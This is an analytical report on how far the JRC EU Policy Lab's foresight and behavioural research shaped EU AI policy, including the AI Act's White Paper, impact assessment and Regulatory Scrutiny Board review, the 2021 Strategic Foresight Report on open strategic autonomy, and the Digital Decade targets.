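# The influence of the JRC EU Policy Lab's foresight and behavioural research on EU AI policy

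## How foresight is meant to reach EU law, and how often it does

The EU Policy Lab is a unit of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. It works on foresight, behavioural insights (how people respond to rules and information) and design for policy, and helps the Commission departments that draft EU legislation use them. Since 2020 the Commission has published a White Paper on artificial intelligence, proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024, and set digital targets for 2030, called the Digital Decade. It is hard to establish how much of the Lab's work went into those texts, because foresight seldom enters a law directly. It first passes through other documents, each of which also has other authors and sources.

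### The Policy Lab and its place in the Commission

The Lab's foresight team is the Competence Centre on Foresight, which the European Commission launched in June 2018. The Commission's page *Competence Centre on Foresight* lists the Centre's tasks: watching for emerging issues that policymakers have not yet noticed, running studies and short workshops for the policy departments (the directorates-general, or DGs), training officials, and contributing to the Commission's annual Strategic Foresight Report.

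The European Parliament's research service, the EPRS, explained in June 2025 that the Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's work, writes the Strategic Foresight Reports, and the JRC supplies the underlying research. The European Commission's page *Strategic foresight* describes a similar split, with coordination on one side and know-how and methods on the other. Formally, the reports are communications of the whole Commission, including the European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025). A legislative document that cites one of them therefore draws on the Policy Lab's work indirectly, and an outsider often can't tell how much.

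In 2019 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made one of her vice-presidents responsible for embedding foresight in policymaking. That responsibility now lies with the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport. In *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Borges de Castro (2024) complained that von der Leyen had presented her second Commission without explicitly mentioning foresight. He wanted responsibility for it placed higher, in a dedicated directorate at the very top.

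### The methods

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform decisions in the present. It differs from forecasting, which looks for the most probable future.

Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of developments that could become important, such as a technique that so far exists only in a few laboratories. A megatrend is a long-term change that is already observable and will probably continue for decades. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023), the manual for officials who prepare legislation, lists fourteen, including climate change and migration. AI has no separate entry; the closest is "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity". Scenarios are consistent descriptions of plausible futures, and analysts use a set of them to see how a policy would fare in each.

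The choice of foresight method matters for AI because the technology changes so quickly. Megatrends are already visible, so a megatrend exercise will rarely identify a capability that nobody expected, whereas horizon scanning and scenarios at least could.

### The routes into law

Foresight can enter the EU's policy cycle when the Commission sets its agenda, assesses the impact of a planned law, or evaluates an existing one. Stoermer (2022) presented this scheme on behalf of the Competence Centre in *Foresight for Better Regulation in the European Commission*.

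Foresight is meant to shape the European Commission's agenda through the Strategic Foresight Reports. In its *Questions and Answers* on the first report, from 2020, the Commission promised that later reports would inform the president's State of the Union address, the annual work programmes and the Commission's multi-annual planning. The best case for this route comes from industrial policy. *Strategic foresight as a beacon for the new EU industrial policy* (2024), an article in the *European Law Journal*, argues that the reports, together with new participatory structures, helped to bring "resilience" and "open strategic autonomy" into the Commission's industrial strategy. (Open strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act on its own where necessary while staying open to trade and cooperation.) This may well be right, but it is hard to prove, because the pandemic and the supply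 shortages of those years were pushing politicians towards the same words anyway. A theme can also drop off the agenda despite years of foresight. Euronews (2024) pointed out that sustainability, a constant of the EU's future-oriented recommendations, was missing from the draft priorities for 2024–2029.

When the Commission makes a major proposal, it publishes an impact assessment, which analyses the problem and the options for solving it. The instructions for writing one are in the Better Regulation guidelines and toolbox. The Commission added foresight to them in 2021, as Tool #20, but the new rules only applied from January 2022, too late for the AI Act's impact assessment, which was published in 2021.

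Tool #20 has three steps. First, officials identify the megatrends or scenarios that bear on the problem. Second, they work out how these would change the problem over the long term, and for whom, and adapt the policy objectives. Third, they design options that would still work under the changed conditions, look for weak points in the alternatives, and consider whether the policy might itself affect the trend. The steps apply "where relevant" and "in a proportionate way", so a department short of time can do very little.

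The Competence Centre offers workshops to help. In the megatrends workshop, officials from the departments involved spend about three hours looking ahead ten years or more. They start from the underlying problem rather than the planned measure. Stoermer gives the example of the EU scheme that provides fruit, vegetables and milk in schools, where the starting point would be children's eating habits. The officials then select the relevant megatrends, including ones people tend to overlook, and work out their consequences for the problem and for the policy's objectives and options.

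The scenario format takes two three-hour sessions. Participants use four ready-made futures, such as "Storms" and "Struggling synergies", and mark how each policy option would perform in each. They look for options that are robust in nearly all four. If an option does badly, they can adapt it, reject it or plan for the contingency. Stoermer calls this "wind tunnelling". This format has the clearest path to changing a law of anything the Centre offers for impact assessments, because it ends in a judgement on the policy options themselves.

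Evaluation, in which the Commission looks back at how a law has worked, is the weakest route. Officials already have to ask whether a law is still relevant, and Tool #20 extends the question to whether it will be relevant in the future. But *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation* (De Vito and Taffoni, 2023) compared the EU with Wales and Portugal and found that all three were at an early stage of using foresight in evaluation. Governments tend to run foresight once, while setting the agenda or formulating a policy, and then not follow it up. The paper also notes that Tool #20 contains less guidance for evaluators than for people who write impact assessments. The questions it suggests for evaluators come from the UK Government Office for Science: were the assumptions behind the policy robust, and did anything happen that the policy could not adapt to?

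### What counts as uptake

Foresight mentioned in a Commission document may have had a lot of influence or none, so it helps to grade uptake by whether the foresight was only cited, was used in the analysis, or was shown to have changed a decision.

Citation is easy to establish because the reference is on the page. Showing that officials used foresight in the analysis requires identifying a step that relies on it, such as a baseline (the projection of what happens without new policy) whose assumptions come from a foresight study, or an option that responds to a challenge the study identified. Showing that foresight changed a decision requires much more, namely an earlier version in which the decision was different and evidence linking the change to the foresight work, such as minutes, a reviewer's opinion or testimony from officials who were there.

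Such evidence exists for other influences on EU law. When the Commission prepared its rules for media services, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of draft impact assessments, asked for better analysis of several measures, including regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing new products). The Commission then dropped the sandboxes from the planned measures, so the influence can be traced from the draft through the Board's comment to the changed outcome. Nobody has yet traced the influence of foresight this way across many laws. The available studies mostly measure citation and use.

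### Counting foresight in 219 impact assessments

The widest count is in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026), which the think tank CEPS produced for the Commission's research department. The study is mainly about how the Commission considers innovation when it prepares laws, and foresight is one part of that. It covers 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025, including the AI Act's, and has a separate case study of the AI Act.

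The team used AI systems to help analyse the texts. An assessment scored 1 if it used foresight explicitly and substantively to inform an analytical choice, such as the problem definition, the baseline or the design of options. It scored 0.5 if it described future developments as context, without structured analysis, and 0 if it showed no evidence of foresight. The team also coded problem definition, baseline, options and the treatment of uncertainty separately. On the grades above, 0.5 is close to "cited" and 1 is close to "used in the analysis". The scale doesn't measure whether foresight changed a decision, so even a score of 1 doesn't show that it did.

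Of the 219 assessments, 66 (30%) explicitly mentioned foresight, horizon scanning, scenarios or megatrends. Around 15 to 20%, or 33 to 44 assessments, used such concepts to shape the baseline or the options. The 30% figure may slightly overstate how often foresight was used, because "scenario" is also a common word in economic modelling. Renda and colleagues warn that the EU Reference Scenario, a standard set of projections that one of the transport assessments relies on, does not come from foresight methods.

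The assessments that Renda and colleagues examined contained practically no horizon scanning or anticipation of emerging technologies. Commission departments also did not develop alternative scenarios and test their options against them, so the assessments showed almost no sign of the wind-tunnel exercise that Stoermer was teaching in 2022. Departments worked from a single baseline, which in most cases extended current trends without explicitly considering technological disruption. For AI, this is the more worrying half of the findings, because disruption is what one would most want foresight to anticipate.

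The assessments differ widely in how much they use foresight. One, on information for retail investors, cites the 2023 Strategic Foresight Report only for a single figure, the €620 billion a year of extra investment that the EU's green and energy goals require. The assessment for an EU Talent Pool drew on a foresight analysis of four sectors by CEDEFOP, the EU's agency for vocational training. Renda and colleagues think the analysis had a more substantial effect on how the Commission understood the problem.

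The transport files fall in between and are harder to judge. The assessment on roadworthiness tests includes megatrends in its baseline, which counts as use. It also includes the claim that its analysis "incorporates throughout all its dimensions relevant foresight tools", and the same sentence appears in the assessment on the weights and dimensions of lorries. Officials may have done serious work behind both, but the repeated sentence is weak evidence of it.

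Renda and colleagues nonetheless judge the uptake of foresight "very significant, and growing". This seems generous as a description of influence, since seven assessments in ten do not mention foresight at all, but it is easier to accept as a description of habit in some departments, above all transport, where a passage on megatrends has become normal. They attribute most of the uptake to the annual Strategic Foresight Reports, which they credit to the JRC. The EPRS names the Secretariat-General as the author instead, and the reports' status as Commission communications supports the EPRS account. If most of the references are to the annual reports, then most of the 66 assessments are evidence of the reach of a Secretariat-General document, and only indirectly of the reach of JRC research.

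### A workshop that left a record

One case can be traced directly to the Policy Lab. The Commission's health department was preparing a proposal on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques, which are newer methods of altering genetic material. On 15 February 2022, the Competence Centre on Foresight held a megatrends workshop for the proposal's impact assessment. It identified four megatrends as highly relevant: resource scarcity, shifting health challenges, climate change and environmental degradation, and continuing urbanisation.

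That is documented use in the analysis, with a named team, a date, a method and a result that officials reported in the assessment. It doesn't show that a decision changed, because Renda and colleagues report no option that the department added, dropped or rewrote afterwards. It is also unclear how much the result added, since anyone working on new crop varieties in 2022 would have had climate change and scarce resources in mind. The workshop may have put the arguments in better order, or brought urbanisation into a discussion that would otherwise have left it out, but the published findings don't show whether it did.

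Few Commission impact assessments draw on a dedicated foresight study. In an EPRS briefing, *The use of strategic foresight in Commission impact assessments*, Anghel (2024) examined 63 assessments from January 2020 to December 2023 and found that nine were supported by a dedicated study using foresight methods. The JRC carried out most of these studies, and outside contractors did two. Anghel attributed the small number to the time and money such studies take. She also found that the number of assessments with a foresight component rose over the period, which fits the CEPS finding of growth, but that departments still differed greatly in the method, clarity and consistency of their foresight work.

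The Regulatory Scrutiny Board has pressed for more consistent use of foresight and wants it in the sections of assessments on problem definition and policy options, where it could affect the outcome. According to De Vito and Taffoni, the Board found in its 2022 report that eighteen of the assessments it had scrutinised took adequate account of foresight.

Part of the trouble is that it was never very clear how foresight and impact assessment should fit together. Radaelli and Taffoni (2022), in *What is the role of foresight in impact assessment?*, thought it uncontroversial that the two can work together, but less obvious exactly how. De Vito and Taffoni build on that brief to describe a loop in which lessons from evaluating old laws inform foresight, which then feeds into the impact assessment of the next law. The idea is attractive, but it depends on evaluation, the stage where foresight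 is least established.

Foresight's influence also depends on impact assessments that offer a real choice. *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 143 of them for the EPRS and rated their overall quality satisfactory, at 3.5 out of 5. But in about a third, the options were not all realistic alternatives, and in some, the Commission had built the options around one another. Testing such options against four future scenarios would yield little useful information.

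Sometimes there is no impact assessment at all. In the first year of its current mandate, the Commission passed several initiatives through urgency procedures, including some of its proposals to simplify existing law. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, a communication of April 2026, the Commission promised to accompany more initiatives with an assessment and to design rules that "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations". It left the detail to a later revision of the guidelines and the toolbox.

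## The 2020 White Paper and the AI Act

The AI Act went through every stage at which foresight is supposed to enter EU law: a policy paper, an impact assessment and a review by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The documents are public, so readers can check which JRC research the Commission cited and how it used that research.

### JRC research in the White Paper

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020, setting out options for a future law. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI and a voluntary quality label for the rest. A use would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the specific use carried significant risks. For example, healthcare would be a risky sector, but a hospital's appointment scheduler would not be a risky use. Recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at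 a distance, for instance by their faces) would always count as high-risk.

The text of the White Paper never names the JRC. One footnote links to a JRC study of the supply of and demand for people with advanced digital skills, without naming the unit that produced it. The Commission cited the study only to support a sentence on skills shortages, in the part of the paper about investment rather than regulation.

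To show that AI can discriminate, the White Paper also cites a 2019 conference paper by Tolan, Miron, Gomez and Castillo on risk assessment in Catalonia's juvenile justice system. The Commission noted that algorithms that predict reoffending can give different results for women and men, or for nationals and foreigners. The White Paper doesn't present this as JRC work, but it probably is. AI Watch, the service through which the JRC and the Commission's digital department (DG CNECT) monitor AI in Europe, lists research on "AI fairness in criminal justice" in a timeline of the JRC's AI work. It also describes HUMAINT, a JRC project begun in 2018 to study the effects of algorithms on society. If the paper came from that project, the White Paper's analysis used JRC research for one of its two examples of biased systems. That research was about existing algorithms, though, and wasn't foresight.

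The European Commission took the White Paper's forecasts from market research firms. IDC predicted that the world's annual production of data would grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025, and Gartner expected much more processing to move out of data centres and into cars, appliances and factory robots. The Commission used these forecasts to argue that Europe, which was weak in consumer platforms, could do better with industrial data. The White Paper contains no scenarios and does not consider what would follow if the forecasts were wrong.

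The White Paper recognised that AI would change. It called for a flexible definition, a list of risky sectors that the Commission would review periodically, and a European governance structure whose tasks could include "identifying emerging trends". This is a modest form of anticipatory governance, which means building foresight into institutions so that they can act before a technology's effects are fixed. But the White Paper left the foresight to the proposed governance structure, which did not yet exist.

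### JRC research in the impact assessment

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its sections on the problem and the policy options cite three published JRC works, all in footnotes.

The most important report is *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which AI Watch proposes a working definition of AI made up of a short taxonomy and a list of keywords for the main areas of research. The Commission observed that the definition of AI is "highly contested" and cited the report for its analysis of competing definitions. The Commission also mentioned a forthcoming update covering 37 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and three market reports, going back to 1955.

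The Commission then set out a different definition, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and based its main options on it. The OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, with varying degrees of autonomy. The Commission preferred this definition because it did not depend on a particular technique, was broad enough to cover the uses that worried officials, and would be compatible with the rules of the EU's main trading partners. It adjusted the wording slightly so that generated content, such as deepfakes, would count as an output. It rejected a definition limited to a specific technique, such as machine learning, because that could quickly become outdated.

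The JRC's taxonomy may still have helped when the Commission considered adding a list of AI techniques to the OECD definition, since a taxonomy of the field would be an obvious place to start. But the assessment's passage on the list does not mention the JRC, so the report counts only as cited.

The second work, the JRC's 2018 flagship report *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, is cited only as a "see also" at the end of a long footnote on risks to human rights. The third is a 2021 report on the cybersecurity of self-driving cars, which the JRC wrote with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission used it to support the point that a security flaw in a system such as a car can directly endanger people. That point is part of the first of the six problems the law was meant to solve, so the report contributed to the analysis, though only in a small way.

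None of these references names the EU Policy Lab or its Competence Centre on Foresight.

The European Commission could have deleted the assessment's three JRC footnotes without affecting its argument, but it needed outside research to estimate what the new rules would cost companies. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) put the cost at about €10,000 per AI application at most, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting the cost of what companies would do anyway, against an assumed average development cost of €170,000. The Commission used these estimates, and without them the section on costs would have had few numbers.

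### The JRC's own account

The JRC rates its influence much higher than the footnotes suggest. On the AI Watch timeline, it claims an "instrumental role" in informing the Act's terminology and risk classification. The JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?*, a review published on 9 April 2026, says that JRC scientists helped policymakers define AI systems, general-purpose AI, foundation models and generative AI. It also says they clarified criteria for transparency, requirements for cybersecurity and standards for high-risk systems, and advised at some of the most critical stages of the negotiations between the Commission, the Parliament and the Council.

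The impact assessment provides some support for the claim about terminology, since the Commission consulted the JRC's work on definitions before choosing the OECD's. It is not evidence for or against the claim about general-purpose AI, because legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act later.

The claim about risk classification is harder to match with the documents. The European Commission explained that it started from 132 uses of AI in a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It added uses that the European Parliament and respondents to the public consultation had identified as high-risk, then assessed them all against a set of criteria. The main text does not mention the JRC at this point, although it refers to further sources in an annex. The idea of grading AI by risk could also have come from elsewhere, since the White Paper had already described a five-level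 scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

The JRC's claim could still be true. An in-house science service can influence a law through meetings and comments on drafts, which usually aren't cited, so counting references will understate what the JRC did, perhaps by a lot. But the JRC has not identified a provision that would have been different without its advice, so the claim remains plausible but unproven. *The European approach to artificial intelligence policymaking* (Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, 2026), a JRC brief from the same year, does not add independent support because it divides the history of EU policy into exploration, transition and maturation, exactly as the April review does.

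Neither the timeline nor the review credits the EU Policy Lab. The timeline names AI Watch, HUMAINT and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the JRC launched in 2023 to help the Commission supervise large online platforms. The review names AI Watch. The timeline mentions foresight once, in a closing promise to provide "analysis and foresight" after the Act's adoption. The review mentions early research on the "development trajectories" of AI, which could include forward-looking work, but it identifies no such study. Because the JRC wrote both texts to show what its science had contributed, the lack of any mention of a foresight exercise that shaped the Act is fairly good evidence that there was no prominent one.

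### How far ahead the Commission looked

The impact assessment's section "How will the problem evolve?", where one would most expect to find foresight, is about half a page long. In it, the European Commission predicted that companies would keep adopting unenforceable ethical principles, that untrustworthy products could provoke a backlash, and that Europeans would then lose some of the benefits of AI. It added that better techniques for making algorithms transparent and fair might help, but unevenly. In the long run, consumers might prefer companies with a good record, which would favour large firms over small ones.

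In this account, AI spreads to more sectors but doesn't become more capable, and there are no alternative scenarios. Elsewhere in the assessment, the Commission observed that advanced models had billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and that companies had to scale up their models to stay competitive. It used this to argue against a fragmented European market, but did not consider what larger models might be able to do. In a footnote, it added that most AI systems were still rule-based, meaning they followed instructions written by programmers.

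In the baseline, the Commission goes a little further and considers a future that departs from the trend, which is the basic step in scenario work. It cites forecasts that the EU's AI market would be worth between €32 billion and €66 billion in 2025, but questions them because the forecasters had not allowed for a public backlash. Its example is facial recognition. In March 2020 one forecaster expected the market to grow by 14.5% a year, but by June IBM had stopped selling the technology, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. The Commission was considering a change in public opinion, however, and assumed that the technology itself would develop smoothly.

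The criteria for high-risk systems also focus mainly on the present. They include how widely people use a system or are about to use it, whether it has caused harm or serious concern, how severe the harm would be, and whether those affected could opt out or reverse the outcome. Officials can apply these criteria much more easily to a recruitment tool already on the market than to a use nobody has thought of yet.

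The Commission proposed that it be able to amend the list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. Each change would need evidence, expert advice, an impact assessment and a transition period. The Commission also hoped that testing in regulatory sandboxes would reveal emerging risks early. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, and arguably better than relying on predictions. Its weakness is that it updates a list of uses, and the next big change might not fit such a list. General-purpose models, for example, have no single intended use, and legislators had to write separate rules for them during the negotiations.

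The sandboxes also show which parts of the Commission's own guidance its officials found useful. The Better Regulation toolbox's chapter on research and innovation, now Tool #22, covers foresight, horizon scanning and experimentation. The impact assessment cites it under its earlier number, Tool #21, in a footnote defining sandboxes. In their 2026 study of 219 impact assessments, Renda and colleagues found sandboxes, pilot schemes or similar clauses in roughly 10 to 15%, mainly in digital, financial and emerging-technology policy. They also concluded that sandboxes had spread further than the toolbox's other instruments, a pattern the AI Act fits.

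The 2026 study includes the AI Act as one of its nine case studies. Its first author, Andrea Renda, had also led the 2021 study on which the Commission based its cost estimates. He therefore knows the file unusually well, but the case study is not a fully independent assessment of how the Commission prepared the Act.

### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft of the impact assessment after a meeting on 16 December 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) gives three main reasons. The draft did not explain how the law would fit with planned rules on liability, did not properly describe the content of the options, and left open whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market.

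Two of the Board's more detailed requests touched on the future. The Board asked how officials could reliably identify high risks when AI systems are complex, unpredictable and continually adapting, and how a changing list of high-risk products could be compatible with legal certainty. A foresight exercise could have helped with the first question, but the Board did not ask for one. The department could answer with criteria and procedures, and it did so in the published assessment, which includes criteria for high-risk systems and transition periods for changes to the list.

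The Board gave a positive second opinion on a version submitted on 23 February 2021. Its remaining request was for a better explanation of the costs, including what they would mean for small companies.

The Board's intervention had visible results elsewhere. It had complained that the draft offered an incomplete set of options and did not explain why officials had discarded some. The published version includes a table of rejected alternatives, among them a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places. In its second opinion, the Board acknowledged "substantial changes", including to the content of the options. If the Board had insisted on scenarios in December 2020, the department would probably have had to produce some.

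### Was it simply too early?

Timing is part of the explanation. The Commission published its first Strategic Foresight Report in September 2020, seven months after the White Paper. By then, the draft impact assessment was nearly finished, and the department submitted it to the Board on 18 November. Tool #20 came later still, and the AI Act's assessment cites the 2017 guidelines.

But timing explains only why the Commission did not have to use foresight. The Competence Centre on Foresight had existed since June 2018, and DG CNECT, the department in charge of the AI Act, already had a working relationship with the JRC through AI Watch, a joint service planned that same year. DG CNECT could have asked for a scenario workshop, but it may not have seen the need, because its immediate problems were to define AI, decide which uses to regulate and estimate the costs. Technical and economic research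 was better suited to all three.

### Human oversight and the Lab's behavioural research

Behavioural research might seem a more promising way for the Policy Lab to influence the Act, because the Act relies on people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Lab studies how people use AI, with a focus on transparency, trust and fairness, and runs experiments aimed at preventing discrimination. Its research questions include whether human oversight is enough to make AI decisions fair.

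A recruiter or loan officer who receives a biased recommendation from an AI system might correct it, accept it because checking takes time, or replace the system's bias with their own. An experiment can separate these possibilities by giving similar professionals recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory system and comparing their decisions. If both groups follow the recommendations, human oversight offers little protection against discrimination.

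In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission considered banning AI for predictive policing, allocating social benefits and border control, as civil society groups had requested. It decided against the bans partly because the new requirements would subject these systems to "meaningful human oversight". It reported that this oversight would cost the user of an AI system an estimated €7,764. But where it set out the requirement, it cited no experiment on whether overseers notice or correct unfair recommendations.

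The requirement for human oversight came from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, not the Policy Lab. In April 2019, the group listed "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The White Paper described several forms oversight could take. A person might have to approve a decision before it takes effect, as with a refusal of social benefits, or review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card application. Someone might also monitor a system and stop it, or its designers might limit the conditions in which it operates. In the impact assessment, the Commission traced its five requirements, including human oversight, to the Expert Group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested.

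The Lab's research therefore matters mainly for how companies and authorities apply Article 14. Evidence that overseers tend to defer to an AI system would be a reason to train them, give them clear authority to overrule it, and check both the system's recommendations and the final decisions for discrimination. The Lab itself favours continuous monitoring of AI systems to detect and reduce bias.

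The JRC could use such findings in its work on the technical standards that will tell companies how to comply with the Act. But in its April 2026 review, the JRC does not mention the Lab's research on overseers or list human oversight among the areas where it influenced the rules. The AI Watch timeline does mention human oversight, in connection with a 2023 article on explainable AI, which refers to techniques that help people understand why a system produced a given result. According to the article, such explanations can support human oversight, but this does not establish whether the overseer will act on them.

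## Strategic autonomy and the Digital Decade

The best-documented link between JRC foresight and a Commission text on technology is in the first footnote of the European Commission's *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* (2021), published on 8 September 2021. There the Commission explains that the report "builds on" a JRC study of open strategic autonomy and outlines the study's method. The report lists ten areas in which the EU could strengthen its autonomy, the third of which covers data management, AI and cutting-edge technologies. The foresight therefore certainly reached the Secretariat-General staff who wrote the text, but what the study contributed to AI policy is less clear.

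### How the JRC ran the exercise

JRC researchers began the work at the end of 2020 and took about nine months, according to a notice reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Shaping and securing the EU’s Open Strategic Autonomy by 2040 and beyond*. They consulted more than a hundred experts and stakeholders from the EU institutions, national governments, universities, think tanks, business and civil society.

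*Shaping and securing the EU's open strategic autonomy by 2040 and beyond* (Cagnin, Muench et al., 2021) presents the results of a foresight study. The team first reviewed the literature and existing policy to establish Europe's existing capabilities and its dependencies on others. Experts and stakeholders then met in a series of workshops to develop scenarios of the EU's global standing in 2040.

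The team also ran a Delphi survey, a method in which experts answer the same questions, usually over several rounds, and can revise their answers after seeing how the others replied. In this survey, the experts ranked a list of "forward-looking issues" by how much each would matter for the EU's autonomy towards 2040. They included officials from the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, and people from industry, academia and international organisations.

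The four scenarios, Green Leadership, Complex Prosperity, Economic Growth Above All and Retreat Inwards, are named after Europe's political and economic course rather than a technology. Technology was one of the five areas the JRC studied, alongside geopolitics, the economy, the environment and society. In the European Commission's *Looking at the future of EU’s Open Strategic Autonomy by 2040*, a short summary on the foresight centre's website, the JRC advises that the EU could achieve "digital sovereignty" by helping start-ups grow and designing technology rules that encourage innovation in line with European values. The summary contains no separate advice on AI.

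### What the Commission took over

The Commission's ten areas extend well beyond technology to health and food, energy, raw materials, finance, skills, defence, global partnerships and the resilience of public institutions. Several closely match the JRC's advice. For example, the JRC recommended a stronger international role for the euro and alliances with like-minded countries. The Commission wanted wider use of the euro in trade and energy markets, and made coalitions with like-minded countries part of its ninth area. These overlaps are probably not accidental, because the Commission acknowledged the study as its basis. But they don't establish that the ideas began with the JRC, since many people in Brussels already shared these ambitions.

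The footnotes are better evidence of what officials took from the study. The Commission cited it for American and Chinese spending on quantum technology, for the projection that Europe's working-age population will shrink by about 16% by 2050, and for a map of the EU's main suppliers of critical raw materials. On those subjects, the Commission used the JRC's work in its analysis, at least as a source of facts.

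There is no such footnote on AI. The Commission's third area is mainly about data and chips. Non-European companies store and process most of the data produced in the EU, which brings the data under foreign jurisdiction and makes it harder to protect. The Commission therefore wanted Europe to build its own data storage capacity. It also wanted more investment in advanced chips and stricter screening of foreign takeovers of European chip production. It relied on a DG CNECT study for the economic benefits of digital technology, which the study estimated at €2.2 trillion in additional GDP by 2030, but added that some economists doubt there is much effect.

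The passage makes two brief points about AI itself. Companies and public authorities will use more of it, and the EU should "safeguard its leading edge" in trustworthy AI. The second point is slightly at odds with the Commission's section on trends, which put the EU's capabilities in AI, big data and robotics level with Japan's and behind those of the United States and China. Both can be true if Europe leads in making AI trustworthy while trailing in AI overall, but the Commission offered no evidence for the lead.

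In its fifth area, on technical standards, the Commission listed AI first among the technologies in which the EU was competing to set the world's rules. Drawing on a book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, it based its confidence on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of multinational companies to follow EU rules everywhere because the European market is so large.

The Commission omitted some of the JRC's material from its treatment of AI. The third area contains nothing on start-ups, although half of the JRC's summary advice on technology concerned them. The Commission also did not report how the Delphi respondents had ranked AI against other issues. These omissions matter because Cagnin and colleagues wanted readers to consider their recommendations together, as parts of a coherent policy.

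The four scenarios are also missing from both the passage on AI and the section on global trends. Officials described a single expected future there, in which the number of connected devices might grow from 30.4 billion in 2020 to 200 billion in 2030. They did not compare Europe's dependence on foreign clouds under the Green Leadership and Retreat Inwards scenarios. Scenario exercises are most useful for such comparisons, so the Commission seems to have used the study more as a source of facts and themes than to test its plans.

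### Which came first

Strategic autonomy was an EU aim long before the JRC studied it. LSE's *SMEs and Open Strategic Autonomy* (2024) traces the concept to the conclusions of the December 2013 European Council, the summit of EU heads of state or government. The Stockholm security policy institute ISDP (2025) dates its emergence to 2013–2016 and its politicisation to 2017–2019. The concept began in defence. ISDP's *Strategic Autonomy, Anyone?* recounts how it spread to other policy areas in the early 2020s and became "open" strategic autonomy in trade.

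"Technological sovereignty" was also in official use before the exercise began. In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission argued that investment in new technologies, infrastructure and digital skills would increase Europe's technological sovereignty.

The JRC's foresight centre explains on the European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports* page that the Commission had already stressed open strategic autonomy in its trade policy review and updated industrial strategy. The JRC's stated aim was to look at the concept "in a systemic way", across many policy areas.

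Footnotes in the 2021 Strategic Foresight Report confirm that it followed the trade policy review and the updated industrial strategy. Commission officials cited the review and the analysis behind the strategy, and took from that analysis the finding that, of 5,200 imported products, the EU was highly dependent on foreign suppliers for 137 in sensitive sectors. The order of events also weakens part of the argument in the *European Law Journal* that the foresight reports helped to bring open strategic autonomy into industrial policy, because the 2021 report came too late to shape the updated strategy. The 2020 report could have shaped it, and so could conversations during the JRC's consultations, but neither would be easy to prove.

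The strongest case for influence on a later law is probably the European Chips Act, a plan to expand chip production in Europe. Von der Leyen announced it in her State of the Union address on 15 September 2021, one week after the 2021 foresight report had called for investment in chips. The foresight reports are supposed to inform that address. But officials had already examined Europe's dependence on foreign semiconductors and cloud services in industrial strategy reviews, which the European Commission summarised in a 2022 staff document. There was also a worldwide chip shortage, so von der Leyen had plenty of reasons to announce the law even without the foresight report.

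The study therefore added detail to a policy that the Commission had already chosen, which is a smaller achievement than putting autonomy on the agenda. Such detail can still be valuable, particularly for a slogan that started in defence and that officials were now applying to medicines, cloud computing and schools.

### The Digital Compass and the 75% target

The Digital Decade began with a communication called the Digital Compass. According to the European Parliament's *Europe’s Digital Decade and Autonomy* (2021), the Commission presented it in March 2021 to set out its ambitions for the EU's digital transformation by 2030. One target was for 75% of European companies to use cloud computing, big data and AI by then.

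The Commission proposed the Digital Decade policy programme, a law to put these targets into effect, on 15 September 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in December 2022. They kept the 75% target, but under the final wording a company counts if it uses at least one of the three technologies. A firm that rents cloud storage but does not use AI therefore counts towards the target, so the figure is not a goal of 75% AI adoption.

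The Compass came out about six months before the 2021 Strategic Foresight Report, so the published foresight can't be the origin of the 75% target. The JRC was already consulting Commission departments in March 2021, and some of its early findings may have reached the officials who wrote the Compass. But in its own account, the foresight centre says the exercise fed into the Strategic Foresight Report and doesn't mention the Digital Decade.

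The Commission also used its policy plan, the Compass, as a source of predictions for its foresight work. The 2021 Strategic Foresight Report cites the Compass twice, once for the expectation that the EU would have its first computer with quantum acceleration by 2025, and once for an estimate that online care and monitoring could save up to €120 billion a year in public health spending.

### Measuring dependence

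The JRC also measures how far the EU depends on others for its technology. This statistical work describes the present, but it is easy to confuse with the foresight work because both use the same vocabulary. The JRC paper *A two-dimensional index to quantify EU-27 autonomy in industrial ecosystems* measures open strategic autonomy through indicators of innovation and production. It finds clear weaknesses in the EU's digital sector, especially in AI and big data.

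For AI policy, that finding is more specific than anything in the third area of the 2021 communication. It identifies AI as one of Europe's weakest points, whereas the Commission had written mostly about the data and chips AI depends on. An index can't show what would happen if a foreign supplier withdrew or a new technology made today's weaknesses irrelevant. Scenarios are better suited to those questions, but officials who have to justify spending usually need a measure of the current gap first.

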